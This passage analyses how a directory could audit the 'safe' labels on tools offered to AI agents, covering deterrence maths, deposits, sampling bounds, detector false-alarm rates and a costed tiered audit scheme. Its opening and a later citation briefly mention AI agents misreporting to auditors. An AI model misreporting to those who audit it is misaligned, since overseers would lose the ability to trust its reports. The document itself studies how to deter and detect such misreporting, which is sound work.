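*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a version of this for AI agents that might misreport to an auditor. It counts the forfeited gain separately and adds any difference in cost between preparing a false report and an honest one.

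Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, apply the same condition to people who might fake part of an application. In their example, being accepted for a loan is worth 1 to the applicant, and the penalty for being caught cheating is 1. Earning a credential to qualify honestly costs 0.6, while misreporting assets costs 0.2. Cheating therefore saves 0.4, but an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is accepted, so the lender must detect at least 20% of false reports (0.4/2) to remove the incentive to cheat. The applicant cheats if the detection rate is 5% and earns the credential if it is 40%.

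Suppose a false label brings a tool supplier $2,000 of extra business. A detection rate of 4% would deter an established company that would lose $50,000 if a directory removed it. A supplier who opened an account yesterday might lose only the $50 it costs to set up another one. Even certain detection wouldn't deter this supplier if it came after they had earned the $2,000, because their expected loss, *pL*, could never exceed $50.

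Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in online communities. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see the record attached to each name. If names are permanent, everybody can trust newcomers and punish only those who have cheated. If names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with even a few malicious or error-prone participants, no arrangement sustains much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers until they have "paid their dues". A host that ignores the safe labels of unknown suppliers distrusts newcomers in the same way, so even honest newcomers' users see extra prompts.

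A **deposit** raises *L* directly. Assuming later audits catch 10% of false labels, *L* must reach $20,000, so the supplier with $50 to lose would have to deposit $19,950. Few hobbyists could afford that. Friedman and Resnick raise the same objection to entry fees, which keep out honest people who expect to gain little.

**Verified identity** stops a supplier from returning under a new name, so *L* includes all the business that person or company could have done later. *L* may still be small for someone who plans to publish only one tool, and a determined cheat can set up another company. Friedman and Resnick propose a more private alternative, in which a certifier gives each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community without revealing who they are.

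With a **check before listing**, the supplier earns nothing until the tool passes. Suppose the check catches 83% of false labels and the supplier forfeits a deposit on failure. Each attempt then has a 17% chance of earning $2,000, worth $340 on average, and an 83% chance of losing the deposit. A deposit of about $410 makes the attempt unprofitable, compared with $19,950 when the directory relies on later audits alone. If the check caught only half of false labels, the deposit would have to be $2,000. A supplier who learns from each rejection, or who designs a tool to fool the check, would have a better chance of passing than these figures assume. The check also covers only the version tested, so a supplier who changes the tool after listing could again earn money before an audit catches the false label.

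### Severe penalties or frequent checks

Because only the product of *p* and *L* appears in the condition, a directory could save money by checking rarely and punishing harshly. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, showed that if offenders care only about their average gain, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment deters just as many of them and costs less to enforce. But if offenders like taking risks, raising the chance of punishment deters them more than raising its severity, and the evidence Becker cites suggests that this was true of serious crimes in the United States.

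A supplier cannot lose more than it has at stake, so the directory can't keep raising *L* to make up for a low *p*. Audits also sometimes accuse honest suppliers, and harsher penalties do them more harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties with more detection. A directory is in the company's position, since a wrongly removed supplier bears most of the harm. They also find that more auditing isn't always better, because once cheating is no longer profitable, extra audits mainly produce more false accusations.

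A directory should also commit to its audit rate in advance. Suppose it instead audits only when it expects the result to be worth the expense. If an audit costs $50 and finding a false label is worth $1,000 to the directory (both assumed), it stops auditing whenever fewer than 5% of labels are false. The share of false labels therefore settles around 5% whatever the penalty, and doubling the penalty only halves the audit rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this known result, the "paradox of penalties", in its own model of an AI system and its auditor. A fixed audit rate of at least g/L, announced beforehand, avoids the problem.

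The audit rate can vary by label. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies policies in which the chance of an audit depends on what each party reports. For tools, nearly all the auditing effort should go to safe labels, since a supplier gains nothing by declaring a harmless tool destructive.

### How many tools to test

A directory can estimate *q*, the share of safe labels that are false, by testing a random sample of the tools labelled safe. The chance of finding no false labels in *n* tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on *q* when the sample contains no false labels. So if 300 tests find none, the directory can be 95% confident that *q* is below about 1%.

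| Damage from a false label | Highest acceptable q | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 15% | About 20 |
| $5,000 | 1.5% | About 200 |
| $50,000 | 0.15% | About 2,000 |

The middle column uses the earlier assumptions about prompts. The last column is a best case, because a sample may contain false labels even when the labels overall are good enough. One false label in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the false-label rate to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

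The sample size depends more on who supplied the tools than on how many the directory lists. If 300 tools were drawn at random from Trofimov and Novikov's census, about 135 would come from Pipeworx, which seems to label most of its tools from a template. Those 135 tests would mainly check whether the template is right. The other 165 could only support an upper limit of 1.8% for everyone else. A directory should therefore sample very large publishers and report their results separately.

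A clean sample also shows less if the auditors' tests miss some false labels. If auditors catch only half of the false labels they examine, for instance because they never try the option that deletes files, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that fewer than 2% of labels are false.

### False alarms when false labels are rare

Software can check every tool instead of a sample, but it misses some inaccurate descriptions and wrongly flags some accurate ones. Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the best-measured example, a detector that compares tools' descriptions with their code. They tested it on 280 accurately described tools and 280 with mismatches they had created with a language model's help. It found 263 of the mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the accurately described tools.

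Half the tools in that test were bad, a much higher share than we would expect in a directory. The following table applies the same error rates to 10,000 tools. This assumes that the detector would do as well on annotations, which nobody has tested.

| Share of tools that are bad | Bad tools found | Bad tools missed | Good tools flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 470 | 30 | 136 | 78% |
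| 1% | 94 | 6 | 141 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 143 | 6% |

As suppliers become more honest, there are fewer bad tools to flag, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. A larger share of the accused suppliers are therefore innocent, so a person should confirm a flag before the directory imposes any penalty.

Results on real tools suggest that missed bad tools are a bigger problem than false alarms. Scaling up the researchers' hand checks to the whole study implies that the detector wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the good tools but missed about 17% of the bad ones. If 5% of tools were bad, about 89% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 86 of 500 bad tools instead of 30.

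The detector found 39 of the 40 tools altered to make undisclosed changes to stored data or settings, which is the part of the test most relevant to annotations. Most of its misses across the whole test involved vague descriptions, which are less of a problem with true-or-false labels.

### An audit scheme by level of risk

These results suggest that the more damage a tool could do if its label were false, the more thoroughly it should be audited. The level of audit should depend on what the tool can access, because its label may be wrong. The scheme below is for a directory of 10,000 tools labelled safe, 3.5% of which are actually destructive. The number of tools at each level is an assumption.

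| Level | Possible damage | Tools | Before hosts act on the label | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to $500 | 7,000 | Software checks the tool | Software checks each change |
| Medium | $500 to $5,000 | 2,500 | Software checks the tool and a person investigates any flag | Auditors also test 600 random tools a year |
| High | Over $5,000 | 500 | A person tests the tool | A person tests every tool again each year |

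At the low level, today's error rate is already acceptable, and the software is needed to keep deliberate mislabelling from pushing it above 15%. At the medium level, the rate has to fall below 1.5%. If the software catches 83% of false labels, the rate should drop to about 0.6%, which the auditors could check with the random tests. With 600 tests, they could find three false labels and still put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.3%.

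Audits can't justify skipping prompts at the top of the high level. The acceptable rate for $50,000 of damage is 0.15%, which is less than one tool in 500. Hosts should keep prompting users about these tools and restrict the tools' access where possible. Testing the tools is still useful because users refuse so few dangerous calls.

The directory draws the random sample and assigns the auditors, and suppliers have no say in either. Auditors test remote tools through ordinary accounts that the supplier can't recognise. A second auditor repeats 20% of the tests without warning, as in the Gujarat experiment.

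The companies that make hosts pay into a common fund because they benefit from showing fewer prompts. Auditors receive a fixed fee per test, plus a bonus when their results match the repeat tests. A new supplier leaves a refundable deposit of about $400, while an established company with a verified identity can rely on its reputation instead. The directory keeps a deposit only after a person has confirmed that the label is false and the supplier has had a chance to appeal. For an honest mistake, removing the safe label until the supplier corrects the mistake is a sufficient penalty.

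A change to a tool's definition or code triggers a recheck, as does a blocked attempt to write, a log showing that a tool labeled read-only deleted something, or a credible complaint. One confirmed false label triggers a check of everything from the same publisher. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found most mismatches on a small share of the servers, which supports this rule. The directory can't detect when a remote tool's code changes, so approval of a remote tool should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days.

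For each tool, the directory publishes the version tested, the date, the method and the result. For each level, it publishes the number of tests, the number of false labels and the upper limit on the error rate, so a host can compare this limit with its own break-even point. It also reports how often repeat tests disagreed with the first ones.

The annual cost depends on prices that nobody has published, so we assume $2 for a software check, $100 to investigate a flag or an appeal, $200 for a random test and $400 for a full test of a high-risk tool.

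| Level | Work in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 software checks and 150 appeals (assumed) | $29,000 |
| Medium | 2,500 software checks, about 117 flags, 600 random tests and 120 repeats | $161,000 |
| High | 500 full tests and 100 repeats | $240,000 |

The total is $430,000, or $43 per tool, before the cost of rechecks and of running the scheme. If each prompt costs ten cents, the medium level would pay for itself if hosts skipped about 640 prompts a year for each tool, or fewer than two a day. The high level accounts for more than half the total and saves hardly any prompts. A directory with less money could omit the high level and tell hosts to ignore safe labels on those 500 tools.
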